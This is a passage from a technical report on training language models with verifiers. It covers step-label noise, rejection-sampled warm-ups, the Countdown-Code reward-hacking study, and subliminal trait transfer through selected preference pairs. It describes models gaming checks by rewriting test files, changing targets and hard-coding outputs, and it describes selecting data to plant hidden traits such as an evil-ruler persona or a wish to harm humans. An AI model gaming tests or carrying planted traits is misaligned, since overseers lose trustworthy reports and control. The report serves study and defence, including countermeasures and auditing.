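Guan and colleagues also used Q-values to choose whole solutions for supervised training, taking the two correct solutions with the highest average Q-value for each problem. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on these scored 78.4% on MATH, compared with 73.4% when an ordinary reward model picked two correct solutions from 32 samples, and 72.4% when two correct solutions were picked at random. The advantage over the reward model's picks was less than half a point on two of the seven benchmarks. The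 search also produced the solutions picked by Q-value, so better steps and better selection may both have contributed.

In the last round, they gave unsolved problems another 64 rollouts and, if necessary, 128. This helped raise the share of Olympiad-level problems with a solution from 62% to 81%. They then examined 20 of the problems still unsolved and found that 19 had a wrong reference answer. When the reference is wrong, every response that matches it is a false positive, and more sampling makes a match more likely. Some of the problems solved only after 100 rollouts probably had wrong references too, and checking a sample of them would help estimate how many.

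### How success counts mislabel steps

The success rate of a step's continuations measures how likely the policy is to reach the right answer from that step, not whether the step is correct. The policy may still reach the right answer after a wrong step, either by repairing the mistake or by making a second one that cancels it. On a hard problem, it may fail almost every time even after a correct step.

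*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two common ways to label a step using sampled continuations. A soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. A hard label marks the step correct if at least one continuation reaches it. Suppose a wrong step and a correct one both succeed in 10% of continuations. With eight continuations, the hard label marks each step correct 57% of the time. With 64, it almost always marks both correct. More continuations also make the soft label a more precise estimate of the success rate, but it still can't separate the two steps because their rates are the same.

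Zhang and colleagues measured the damage by training step-level reward models on labels from different sources and testing them on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step or confirm there is none. The ProcessBench score combines the success rates on solutions with and without errors. The best-of-8 column gives the average accuracy on seven benchmarks when each reward model picks one of eight answers.

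| Source of the step labels | Labelled solutions | ProcessBench | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels worked best for finding errors, even though they covered fewer solutions. Labels from continuations did well on easy problems but badly on Omni-MATH, the hardest part of the test, where the model trained on them located only 12% of the errors and accepted only 54% of the flawless solutions.

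The order is reversed for best-of-8 accuracy, although the differences are small. Zhang and colleagues explain that best-of-8 accuracy counts only final answers. A reward model that passes a right answer with faulty steps can therefore score higher on that test than one that correctly marks it down. A developer who chose between label sources by best-of-N accuracy would tend to keep the source that misses the most errors.

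Pairs of sibling steps avoid part of this problem. Both steps continue the same partial solution, so a hard question lowers both success rates and can leave their order intact. The order is still wrong if a correct step starts a method that the policy rarely completes while its sibling contains a mistake that the policy usually corrects. A reward model trained on such pairs would learn to prefer steps from which the current policy usually reaches the right answer.

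Choosing the extremes also reintroduces the winner's curse, because each Q-value is an estimate from a few rollouts. If four steps each had a true success rate of 50% and eight independent continuations, the highest and lowest estimates would differ by about 36 percentage points on average, purely by chance. Steps deep in a search tree often have fewer than eight visits. Guan and colleagues attribute the weakness of their first reward model to too few rollouts, as they trained it on values from eight rollouts per problem.

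Two methods from 2026 use search results in reinforcement learning without making pairs. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) uses the average success below each branching point as an estimate of its value, so it keeps the size of differences in success, which pairs discard. The estimate depends on how well the policy continues from that point, so it can reward a wrong step that the policy often recovers from. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) derives a limit on the bias that search adds to training updates, based on the share of problems that receive extra search and the weight given to the paths it finds.

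Zhang and colleagues combined two imperfect sources of step labels, keeping a solution only if the continuations and a language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data. A reward model trained on the remaining data found errors much better than one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Developers could filter step pairs from tree search in the same way, by keeping a pair only if a judge also finds a mistake in the rejected step and none in the chosen one. Judges overlook many errors, as the mathematicians' check of Qwen3-8B's answers showed, so some chosen steps would still be faulty.

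## Rejection-sampled fine-tuning before reinforcement learning: the Countdown-Code experiment

Many developers use a verifier without building preference pairs. They fine-tune a model on the responses that pass, then start reinforcement learning. A false positive can do damage twice, because the model learns it during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with the same verifier then rewards it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the effect of a few such responses can spread. A less obvious risk of rejection-sampled fine-tuning is that the policy ends up with fewer ways of solving a problem.

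### What a warm-up is for

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy already produces. If a policy rarely uses the required answer format, or calls its tools incorrectly, nearly every attempt scores zero and the policy has little to learn from. A fine-tuning warm-up raises the share of usable attempts before reinforcement learning begins.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described an influential recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It had first trained a model by reinforcement learning alone. That model reasoned well, but its responses mixed languages and were hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek therefore fine-tuned its base model on thousands of readable worked examples before reinforcement learning. It then sampled responses from the resulting model and kept only the correct ones. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives their number as about 600,000.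 DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks and used the combined data to fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model, which transferred what the earlier copy had learned to the new one. More reinforcement learning followed.

Tencent followed a similar path for a robotics model in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026). It taught the model the format with a few tens of thousands of checked examples, then improved its reasoning with a first stage of reinforcement learning. The model then answered each question four times. Tencent kept responses that passed an answer check and a language model's review of the reasoning, and favoured questions on which the four attempts agreed. It used the remaining examples, about a million, to train an earlier checkpoint, because it considered the range of responses at the end of reinforcement learning too narrow. Restarting solves only part of that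 problem, since the examples still come from the narrow model.

Other recipes differ in which model generates the samples and how strictly they are filtered. *ActICL* (2026) trains each model on 4,000 accepted attempts of its own. *Marathoner* (2026) uses a stronger model, Kimi K3, to attempt 53,000 computer tasks with three sets of tools, and trains a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 40,820 attempts that earned the task reward. *GLM-5* (2026) keeps mistaken steps in its agent data but excludes them from the loss, so the model learns to correct mistakes without learning to make them. Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used but least documented methods in this kind of training.

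Filtering matters when a model learns from sampled attempts. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), fine-tuning GLM-4.6 on 1,181 unfiltered attempts at long tasks halved its average score on five benchmarks, from 0.405 to 0.205, while the same number of filtered attempts raised it to 0.421. Most of that small gain came from a single benchmark, so the filter's main benefit was preventing damage. *T²PO* (2026) found that a warm-up on filtered attempts reduced malformed actions, but that too much of it weakened the model's reasoning and made the reinforcement learning that followed less effective.

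### Why the filter decides what the policy learns

Suppose the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, and let $v(x,y)$ be 1 if the verifier accepts the response and 0 otherwise. The accepted samples then follow the distribution

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,v(x,y)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the share of the policy's responses to $x$ that the verifier accepts. This is the policy's own distribution conditioned on acceptance. Supervised training minimises the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over these samples, which equals the KL divergence from $p$ to the trained policy plus a constant. The minimum is at $\pi_\theta = p$. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the policy therefore learns to write accepted responses, in the same proportions as before.

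*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses this distribution as the ideal target for training with a verifier. It has the smallest KL divergence from the original policy of any distribution that contains only accepted responses.

Rejection sampling is ideal only if the verifier is right. Every accepted response becomes more likely by the same factor, $1/Z(x)$, whether it solves the problem or cheats. As with lucky answers to maths problems, cheats therefore make up a larger share of the accepted responses when the policy rarely solves the problem honestly.

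When a stronger teacher generates the samples, $\pi$ in the formula is the teacher's distribution. The student can then learn from responses it would never have generated on its own.

### Two files and two rewards

Countdown-Code is based on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. The policy receives `solution.py`, which contains the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the expression, and `test.py`, which contains a function that checks the expression. The policy has to return both files in full, so it can change either one.

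The measured reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem, and the experimenters use it only for evaluation. A response counts as cheating when it earns the measured reward but not the true one. In most coding tasks, a person would have to read the response carefully to determine the true reward, but here a few lines of code compute it exactly.

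In one published problem, the task is to make 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. One solution is 83 − 96/6 − 10. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model stopped trying to make 57 and changed the target to 175, which it could reach with 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote that its search had found no valid expression, then changed the test so that it always passed.

### A warm-up in which 1.2% of the examples cheat

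Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 attempts from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 whose tests passed. About 1.2% of those, or roughly 190, were cheats. Without being asked to, o4-mini occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution, for example by replacing the check with one that always returned "True".

The filter barely changed the overall share of cheating, because o4-mini solved nearly every problem. The effect was larger among attempts that did not solve the problem. Only about 400 of these failed the test, so the rest, around a third, passed it by cheating.

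Eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters then went through reinforcement learning with GRPO, using the measured reward and a small reward for correct formatting. Without a warm-up, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the actual game.

Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned those six models on the 15,599 attempts, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Cheating was close to zero at the start, as expected from data with 1.2% cheats. The cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B then rose to between 80% and 90% during training and to over 96% in the final evaluation, while their rates of correct solutions fell. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. The 96% depends partly on how the model generates text, since Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96.3% of responses when it always took the most likely next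 word and in 85.0% when it sampled normally.

This comparison alone does not show that the cheating examples were responsible, because a warm-up also changes a model's style and skill. In a further run with Qwen2.5-7B, Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples, kept the rest of the warm-up and ran the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero. For that model, about 190 of the 15,599 examples therefore made the difference between almost never cheating and almost always cheating.

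The likely reason is that the warm-up made cheating common enough to appear in the responses sampled during reinforcement learning. The run sampled eight responses to each problem and well over 100,000 in total. A cheat with a one-in-a-million chance would probably never have appeared, whereas one with a 1% chance would have appeared more than a thousand times. If seven of the eight responses fail and one cheats, the cheat scores about 2.6 standard deviations above the group's mean, and GRPO pushes the policy strongly towards it. Cheating also brings reward more reliably than doing the arithmetic, since the same edit to the test works on every problem.

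That explanation does not account for Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on the same examples but did not start reward hacking. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training protected it, but did not test this.

### More cheating examples, and a different way to cheat

To see how much the share of cheating matters, Khalifa and colleagues built warm-up sets of 2,000 examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. They tested three models with 3 billion parameters each.

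| Model | Final cheating rate, 5% cheats | Final cheating rate, 10% or 20% cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | 45–52% |

More cheats in the warm-up data made all three models start cheating earlier and raised the final cheating rate in the two Qwen models. Every warm-up set contained some cheats, so the experiment measures the effect of adding more but not the effect of the first few.

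Llama-3.2-3B's cheating rate stayed below 20% after a warm-up with about 190 cheats among 15,599 examples, but reached about 80% after one with 100 cheats among 2,000. For this model, either the share of cheats mattered more than their number, or the extra honest examples protected it from learning to cheat by making it better at the game. Khalifa and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on data poisoning, in which a fixed number of bad samples was enough whatever the size of the dataset. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to cheat in about 60% of responses with no warm-up, more than after any of the three contaminated warm-ups. Apparently, a warm-up made mostly of honest solutions can reduce cheating in a model that would otherwise discover it on its own.

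The warm-up also seems to determine how a model cheats. After its warm-up, Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test file in almost every case, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had no warm-up, never changed the test and always changed the target instead. The models also differ in size, which may explain some of the difference, but the match with o4-mini's method is unlikely to be a coincidence. In the published example, Qwen2.5-7B also writes its reasoning in short passages under headings, probably because Khalifa and colleagues had trained it on summaries of o4-mini's reasoning. Responses were filtered only by test result, so the training data kept o4-mini's style as well as its cheating.

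### Transfer to other programming problems

Khalifa and colleagues then gave three of the trained models problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. Each problem came with up to three visible tests, and the rest were hidden. The researchers used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to identify solutions that exploited the visible tests, such as a function that was meant to add up squares but returned hard-coded values of 6 and 14 for the two tested inputs. A solution that passed the visible tests but contained an ordinary bug did not count as an exploit.

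Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% in the original Qwen2.5-7B to 38% after the warm-up and reinforcement learning. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B it rose from 4% to 41%. Qwen3-8B's share was 3% after the warm-up and rose to 17% only after reinforcement learning. On harder problems from LeetCode, a programming-practice site, the three models' shares ended between 10% and 14%.

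These rates are rough, because GPT-5-nano's judgments matched those of human annotators on between 75% and 96% of HumanEval solutions, depending on the model, but the increases are still large. The cheating that transferred also went beyond one trick, since hard-coding answers is a different method from rewriting the test. However, the HumanEval prompt closely follows the Countdown one. The model receives two files, must return both, and is told that it will be rewarded only if the test passes. The models may have learned to cheat when they see that kind of prompt, and the experiment doesn't show how they behave in ordinary coding work.

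### How well the countermeasures worked

Khalifa and colleagues tried several countermeasures on Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two models that cheated most.

| Countermeasure | Cheating | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Mild warning in the prompt | below 20% | settled near 40% |
| Strict warning in the prompt | below 20% | fell to zero |
| Penalty for detected cheating | below 20% | recovered and kept improving |
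| Inoculation prompting | almost none in testing | fell early, then partly recovered |
| Cheats removed before the warm-up | near zero throughout | about 78%, the highest |

Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that a loophole exists and how to use it, then omits that instruction afterwards. The model cheats almost all the time in training but almost never without the instruction, presumably because it has learned to cheat only when asked.

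The penalty lowered the reward for cheating from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, and the largest penalty worked best. Even then, cheating earned more than an honest failure, which earned 0. The reward therefore favored real solutions where the policy could find them, but still favored cheating on problems it could not solve. That may be why some cheating remained elsewhere. On HumanEval, larger penalties reduced the cheating rate from 38% to 15%, still well above the original model's 3%.

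Khalifa and colleagues recommend removing the cheats before the warm-up if a developer can check the data once, and using a penalty otherwise. They consider removal more demanding because it needs a true check of each solution. But every cheat in Countdown-Code involves an edit to the test, the numbers or the target, so a simple file comparison would have found all of the roughly 190 examples. Most real tasks can't be checked this way. The question of whether removing every cheat is always enough comes up again with data in which no label is wrong.

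### A teacher's samples, not the model's own

Because o4-mini wrote the warm-up data, the experiment tests the effect of filtering a stronger model's outputs by outcome alone. *Marathoner* uses the same arrangement, so the result applies to current practice. It is weaker evidence about models that learn from their own samples.

The conditioning formula suggests that self-sampling is safer before reinforcement learning. Six of the eight models never learned to cheat without o4-mini's examples, so their own accepted samples would probably have contained few cheats or none. Sampling is riskier from a model that has already been through reinforcement learning, as in the DeepSeek and Tencent recipes. If Khalifa and colleagues had sampled from their trained Qwen2.5-7B and kept every response that passed, more than four-fifths of the accepted data would have been cheats, and a fresh copy of the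 model trained on that data would start out cheating. Tencent's review of the reasoning is a sensible precaution here because it can reject a shortcut that the answer check accepts.

### Why accepted samples favour familiar solutions

A warm-up can also reduce the variety of a policy's correct solutions, even when the verifier makes no mistakes. This matters most on hard problems, where only an unusual approach works.

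Perfect conditioning would not cause this, because it keeps the relative odds of all accepted responses. In practice, a developer draws a limited number of samples. Suppose one correct method appears in 20% of attempts at a problem and another in 0.5%. Eight samples include the common method 83% of the time and the rare one 4% of the time. The samples keep the 40-to-1 ratio on average over many problems, but the data for any single problem usually contain only the common method, and training on them moves probability away from the rare one.

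Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, prove a version of this for a simplified form of reinforcement learning. Correct responses that were initially more probable are more likely to gain probability, because the verifier can approve only sampled responses. They call this selection bias, in a narrower sense than the one used so far. They also prove that when every correct response has been found, each gains probability in proportion to what it already had. They consider this a second cause of lost diversity.

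The second result is weaker than it sounds, because one solution can gain more probability than another without changing the ratio between them. If one goes from 20% to 60% and another from 1% to 3%, the ratio is still 20 to 1. Kruszewski and colleagues start from this same property and treat it as the way to preserve diversity. The loss of diversity therefore has to come from limited sampling or from how training approaches its target.

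Kruszewski and colleagues attribute what happens in reinforcement learning to the second of these. Supervised training on accepted samples minimises the KL divergence from the target to the policy, which is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any response in the target. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the divergence from the policy to the target. If the target has two equally likely correct solutions and the policy uses only one, the supervised loss is infinite, but the divergence in the other direction is only log 2, or 0.69. Some recent recipes, including *GLM-5*, drop the KL penalty, and a policy that always uses one correct solution then gets the same reward as one that uses both.

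They tested this on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A model trained with GRPO was much more likely than the original to prove a theorem on the first attempt, but by 16 attempts the original had caught up. For one theorem, the GRPO model wrote the same proof 16 times. They did not include ordinary rejection-sampled fine-tuning in the comparison, so only their theory supports their claim about its diversity.

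### Easy prompts crowd out hard ones

Filtering also changes the mix of prompts. If a developer keeps every accepted response, each prompt's share of the data is proportional to its acceptance rate $Z(x)$. A problem the policy solves 90% of the time therefore supplies nine times as much data as one it solves 10% of the time.

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) measured this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and puzzles about sets of numbers. The model answered 100 puzzles 192 times each. Of the 7,961 responses kept for training, only 595 were answers to the 34 hard puzzles. Fine-tuning raised the share of new puzzles solved from 67.3% to 69.6%, while GRPO with the same puzzles and number of samples reached 78.8%. Most of GRPO's gain came from hard puzzles, on which the fine-tuned models did no better than the original.

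Neither method helped the model solve puzzles it couldn't solve before. With 64 attempts per puzzle, the original model solved 98% of a test set and the GRPO models solved about 96%. No fine-tuned model did better than the original. The original model had almost no room for improvement, so this is weak evidence about harder tasks.

One remedy is to limit the easy prompts. *EmbodiedMind* (2026) keeps prompts that the model solves only some of the time, adds a controlled share of easy ones, and leaves out those it never solves. Chaudhry tried something similar by dropping the puzzles that the model had always or never solved in eight attempts. Accuracy fell by 2.7 points, about as much as it could change when the same model ran on a different machine. But the remaining puzzles still contributed responses in proportion to their acceptance rates, so a fixed number of responses per puzzle would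 have been a better test. Chaudhry lists this as an untried improvement.

### Asking for different approaches

Drawing more samples adds little variety, because most of them repeat the policy's most likely approach. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) instead has the model plan several approaches to a problem before solving it. One method, GROOT, has the model draw up a tree of possible decisions and picks different paths through it. The other adapts Verbalized Sampling, an earlier technique in which the model lists options with estimated probabilities. Each approach then goes into a separate prompt as a hidden instruction, and the model writes a full solution as if it had not been given the approach.

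They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems that it had solved at most twice in 64 attempts, and tested it on equally hard problems from two other collections. The table gives the chance of at least one correct solution in 8 or 64 attempts.

| Warm-up data | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Correct responses, 4 ordinary samples per problem | 1.1% | 5.2% |
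| Correct responses, 64 ordinary samples per problem | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| Correct responses, 4 samples from GROOT | 6.7% | 15.5% |
| Correct responses, 4 samples from Verbalized Sampling | 7.6% | 17.5% |
| Only *incorrect* responses, 4 samples from Verbalized Sampling | 5.4% | 14.8% |

Drawing sixteen times as many ordinary samples helped far less than asking for different approaches. Most surprisingly, incorrect solutions with varied approaches made better training data than correct solutions with the usual approach (last row). On problems this hard, the policy seems to gain more from learning to try other methods than from training on a few finished solutions. This finding is unlikely to hold for problems the policy mostly gets right, because its usual approach works well on them.

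The original model's failures determined which problems were in the test, so its scores may be slightly too low. This does not affect the comparison between the trained models, which were all tested on the same problems.

### Rewarding rare solutions

Other remedies change reinforcement learning rather than the warm-up data. Gai and colleagues give correct responses, but not incorrect ones, a bonus that grows as the response's probability under the original policy falls. They found that this improved the chance of success both on the first attempt and over many attempts. Giving the bonus to all responses helped on Countdown, where most problems have many solutions, but hurt performance on MATH-500, where most have few.

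Kruszewski and colleagues replace the objective with a family of divergences that ranges between the two directions described above. Near the supervised end, their method proved more theorems in 256 attempts than any other method they tested. Near the other end, it matched GRPO on the first attempt and usually kept more variety.

None of these studies tested a verifier that the policy could cheat. With such a verifier, the remedies for lost diversity could make cheating worse. The bonus used by Gai and colleagues is proportional to $-\log \pi(y\mid x)$, so a cheat with a probability of one in a million would receive six times the bonus of a solution with a probability of one in ten. A policy that has to list different ways to make a test pass may include editing the test. A warm-up that accepts incorrect responses for variety removes the filter that would have caught such an edit. A developer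 who wants rare solutions therefore needs a stricter check of how each one obtained its reward, such as the file comparison that would have been enough in Countdown-Code.

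## Bias from selection when no label is wrong

In the Countdown-Code experiment, removing about 190 cheating examples before the warm-up was enough to keep one model from cheating. But several experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that even when a developer labels every response correctly and drops the bad ones, training on the rest is not always safe.

### Honest answers sampled under a prompt to cheat

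In a 2025 coding experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, one problem asked for a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, and the wrong test listed 20 as the correct output for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. Correct code fails that test, so the only way to pass it is to write a special case for those inputs, which the researchers counted as cheating.

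The researchers used a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's request) to tell the model to pass the tests even if that required special cases. The model then cheated in 28% of its responses. To find honest responses, the researchers drew ten per problem, had a language model remove any remaining cheats, and checked many of the rest by hand, which caught two or three more. This left 146 responses, all with honest code.

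They then fine-tuned the model on these responses, either keeping the cheating prompt or removing it. The model trained with the prompt cheated less on new problems of the same kind, but the model trained without it cheated significantly more than before training, even though every training response was honest. Undetected cheating in the training responses is unlikely to explain this result, because the increase also appeared in a multiple-choice version of the task, where no judge was needed to identify cheating.

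The conditioning formula for rejection sampling shows what the filter left behind. If $s$ is the system prompt used for sampling, the accepted responses follow

$$p_s(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi(y\mid x,s)\,v(x,y)}{Z_s(x)}$$

A perfect verifier makes $v$ correct but does not remove the influence of $s$. A policy trained on these responses without the prompt learns to write as if the prompt were there, except in whatever the verifier checks. In this case the verifier checked only the code, but the responses also contained reasoning. The test cases came up in half of the reasoning traces, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% included a remark that one was wrong. On the smallest-of-three problem, the reasoning included a possible workaround for the wrong test, but the final code was the correct function.

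Training on honest examples can raise a model's cheating rate, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose 10% of a model's responses include reasoning about passing the tests, and the model cheats in 40% of those, for an overall cheating rate of 4%. After training on the filtered responses, half of its responses include this reasoning and it cheats in only 20% of those, so its cheating rate rises to 10%. If a model instead started with this reasoning in 90% of its responses and cheated in 50% of those, its cheating rate would be 45%, and the same training would lower it.

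The results for other models fit this pattern. The researchers trained several larger OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest responses with the prompt removed. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often. In every model, cheating was higher than after training on the same responses with the prompt left in.

The objection that the data were not really clean is probably largely right, since the lesson was visible in the reasoning. The effect's transfer to other models also suggests that it came from the visible content of the traces, because hidden signals tend to work best between copies of the same model. Training on the code alone would show how much of the effect depends on the reasoning, but the researchers did not try this. For now, the experiment shows that correct labels on final answers are not enough when the model also learns from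 the reasoning.

The researchers also found that training on the honest responses without the prompt produced nearly as much cheating as training on a set made up entirely of cheats. The comparison is less striking because they kept the prompt when training on the cheats. A model trained that way can learn to cheat only when asked, as with inoculation prompting in Countdown-Code.

The researchers doubt that this mechanism explains why leading models cheat today. But sampling under one prompt and training under another is common. PACE, for example, includes the correct answer in the prompt during sampling but not during training.

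### Selecting ordinary pairs for a hidden trait

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, changed a model's behaviour by choosing which existing preference pairs to train on. They wrote no new responses and altered no labels. Their method, logit-linear selection, starts from a system prompt $s$ that describes the desired trait, such as a love of owls. It gives each pair the score

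$$w = \big[\log \pi(y_w\mid x,s) - \log \pi(y_l\mid x,s)\big] - \big[\log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Each pair's score is how much the system prompt raises the model's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one. If the chosen response's log-probability is higher by 2.0 without the prompt and by 2.3 with it, the score is 0.3. The method adjusts scores for response length and keeps the highest-scoring pairs. A student model then trains on those pairs with DPO, without the system prompt.

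The score is also the quantity inside the DPO loss, $h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)$, with the prompted model in place of the trained policy. The selected pairs are therefore those that a prompted model would already fit best. An unprompted student can fit them by behaving as if it had the prompt.

### Why many weak correlations add up

The explanation of Aden-Ali and colleagues depends on a regularity in language models. Imagine a table with a row for every system prompt and a column for every prompt and response, where each entry is the log-probability of that response. The table is unimaginably large, but a much simpler one approximates it well. Each system prompt gets a vector $\phi(s)$ and each prompt with its response gets a vector $\psi(x,y)$, both with about 10,000 entries, such that

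$$\log \pi(y\mid x,s) \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(x,y)\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A table with this structure has low rank. The effect of a system prompt $s$ is then a single direction, $v = \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. A pair's score is approximately how far the difference between its two response vectors points along $v$.

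As a simplified example, suppose each pair's difference vector has length 1 and points in a random direction in 10,000 dimensions. Its component along $v$ is zero on average, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. We keep the 25,000 pairs with the largest components out of 250,000. Their components average only 0.0175, so each kept pair's vector is still almost at right angles to $v$, and a person reading the pair would see no connection with owls.

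At the start of DPO, all pairs have equal weight, so the first update follows the sum of their vectors. Along $v$, the 25,000 components have the same sign and add up to 439. In the other directions they mostly cancel, leaving a combined length of about 158. The sum therefore points mostly along $v$, with a cosine of 0.94. For 25,000 pairs chosen at random, the cosine would typically be around 0.01. For 100 of the selected pairs, it would be only 0.17, so reading a small sample is a poor way to find the trait.

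Unlike random vectors, real pairs share the direction of whatever the annotators preferred, so the student also learns that preference. Aden-Ali and colleagues think this is why preference pairs work better than ordinary supervised examples, whose vectors tend to point towards one shared behaviour and vary less.

They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a student that nearly minimises the DPO loss on the selected pairs changes its preferences in a way that correlates with the effect of the system prompt. The main assumptions are that the vectors $\psi$ hardly change during training and that the student starts out similar to the model that scored the pairs. The theorem guarantees some correlation but not that the trait will be strong enough to notice.

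### Owls, other languages and an evil ruler

The lecture *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) describes the main experiments in this work. The researchers used OLMo 2 7B, a predecessor of OLMo 3, to score the pairs in Tulu 2.5, a public dataset for training helpful assistants. They removed pairs openly related to the trait, then kept the top-scoring tenth of the rest.

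To test animal preferences, they dropped every pair that mentioned the animal, then asked the trained model ten general-knowledge questions, 100 times each, and counted how often the animal came up. In one answer about personal budgeting, the model described a large unexpected bill as an elephant in the bushes. To make a model reply in another language, they trained it only on English pairs, selected using a prompt to always answer in that language. To change a model's persona, they selected pairs using a prompt that described an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity. When asked how it would handle challenges to its authority as the ruler of a kingdom, the trained model proposed punishing dissent harshly and rewriting public narratives. All three traits appeared in trained models that had no system prompt.

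The kingdom example is weaker evidence than the elephant example because its question is likely to get a despotic answer anyway. The language result is the hardest to explain by leftover content, because it is easy to check that a response is in English.

Earlier work on hidden traits found much less transfer between different models. In the original demonstration, *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues trained a student model on number sequences written by a teacher model that preferred owls, and the student came to prefer owls too. This worked only when the teacher and student shared a base model. Logit-linear selection also works across model families, as one would expect if different models represent prompts and responses in similar ways. The seminar slides *Subliminal Effects* (2026) list students other than OLMo 2 for the animal and persona experiments, but only OLMo 2 for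 the instruction-following experiment.

### A biased judge choosing from five samples

Logit-linear selection picks from an existing set of pairs, whereas the methods in the earlier sections sample new responses and pair the best with the worst. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether sampling and pairing responses this way can also transmit a trait. A neutral Qwen model continued each number sequence five times. A second copy of the model, acting as judge, scored each continuation by how much more likely it became when the judge was prompted to love a certain animal. The highest-scoring continuation became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected response.

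One student was trained by DPO on these pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed. Both were then asked to pick a favourite animal from a list. The first student gave the judge's favourite animal a higher probability than the second did on 82% of questions for cats, 96% for lions and 52% for pandas (chance is 50%). For two of the three animals, the judge therefore passed on its preference by ranking sequences that a neutral model had written.

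That judge needed access to exact probabilities, which most language-model judges do not use. In a test closer to common practice, the judge compared two sequences and picked one in writing. With the same animal prompt, the figures were 0%, 12% and 34%. Magistrali and colleagues describe this as robustness. Both students gave the judge's animal a higher probability than a control model did on more than half of the questions, but the student trained on reversed labels did so more often. So the direction of the labels did not pass on the judge's preference as it had in the first test. A judge already fine-tuned to love the animal gave mixed results. The evidence that ordinary written judgements pass on a hidden trait is weak.

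### Recovering the trait from the data

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, looked for a way to find such a trait before training on the data. They used OLMo 2 1B to select 25,000 of the 740,000 pairs in Tulu 2.5, once for sycophancy and once for a wish to harm humans. DPO on either set strengthened the trait it was selected for, compared with DPO on random pairs. They tested five student models, four of them unrelated to the model that selected the pairs.

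The detection method SALVE leaves the model's weights fixed and instead searches for a system prompt that makes the model fit the data.

1. Put 256 trainable vectors where the system prompt would go, and adjust them to lower the DPO loss on the pairs.
2. Ask the model to state its system prompt, which turns the vectors into ordinary text.
3. Build the text one sentence at a time, each time keeping the four drafts that give the lowest loss on a batch of training pairs.

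One prompt recovered for the harmful trait told the model to imagine being a malevolent AI whose purpose was to cause suffering. Hu and colleagues scored the recovered prompts by having one language model read each prompt and predict five ways training might change behaviour, and a second model check whether any prediction matched the trait. For almost all students, at least one of three runs produced a high-scoring prompt. Prompts recovered from random pairs were almost always generic and scored near zero.

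An auditor could use this method without knowing what to look for and without finding any suspicious example. The contrast with random pairs matters most for this use, because an auditor needs few false alarms. The recovered text can contain invented details, so it still needs careful reading. For example, one prompt about avoiding criticism of people also included text about carbohydrates.

Two other limits matter more for a real audit. Hu and colleagues tested only datasets built around a trait that a prompt can describe, and a dataset's main effect may hide weaker ones. In their experiments with number sequences, SALVE also recovered traits that the students did not acquire in training, so a recovered prompt is a reason to test the trained model for that trait but doesn't prove that the model has it.

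### Ordinary selectors with no planted target

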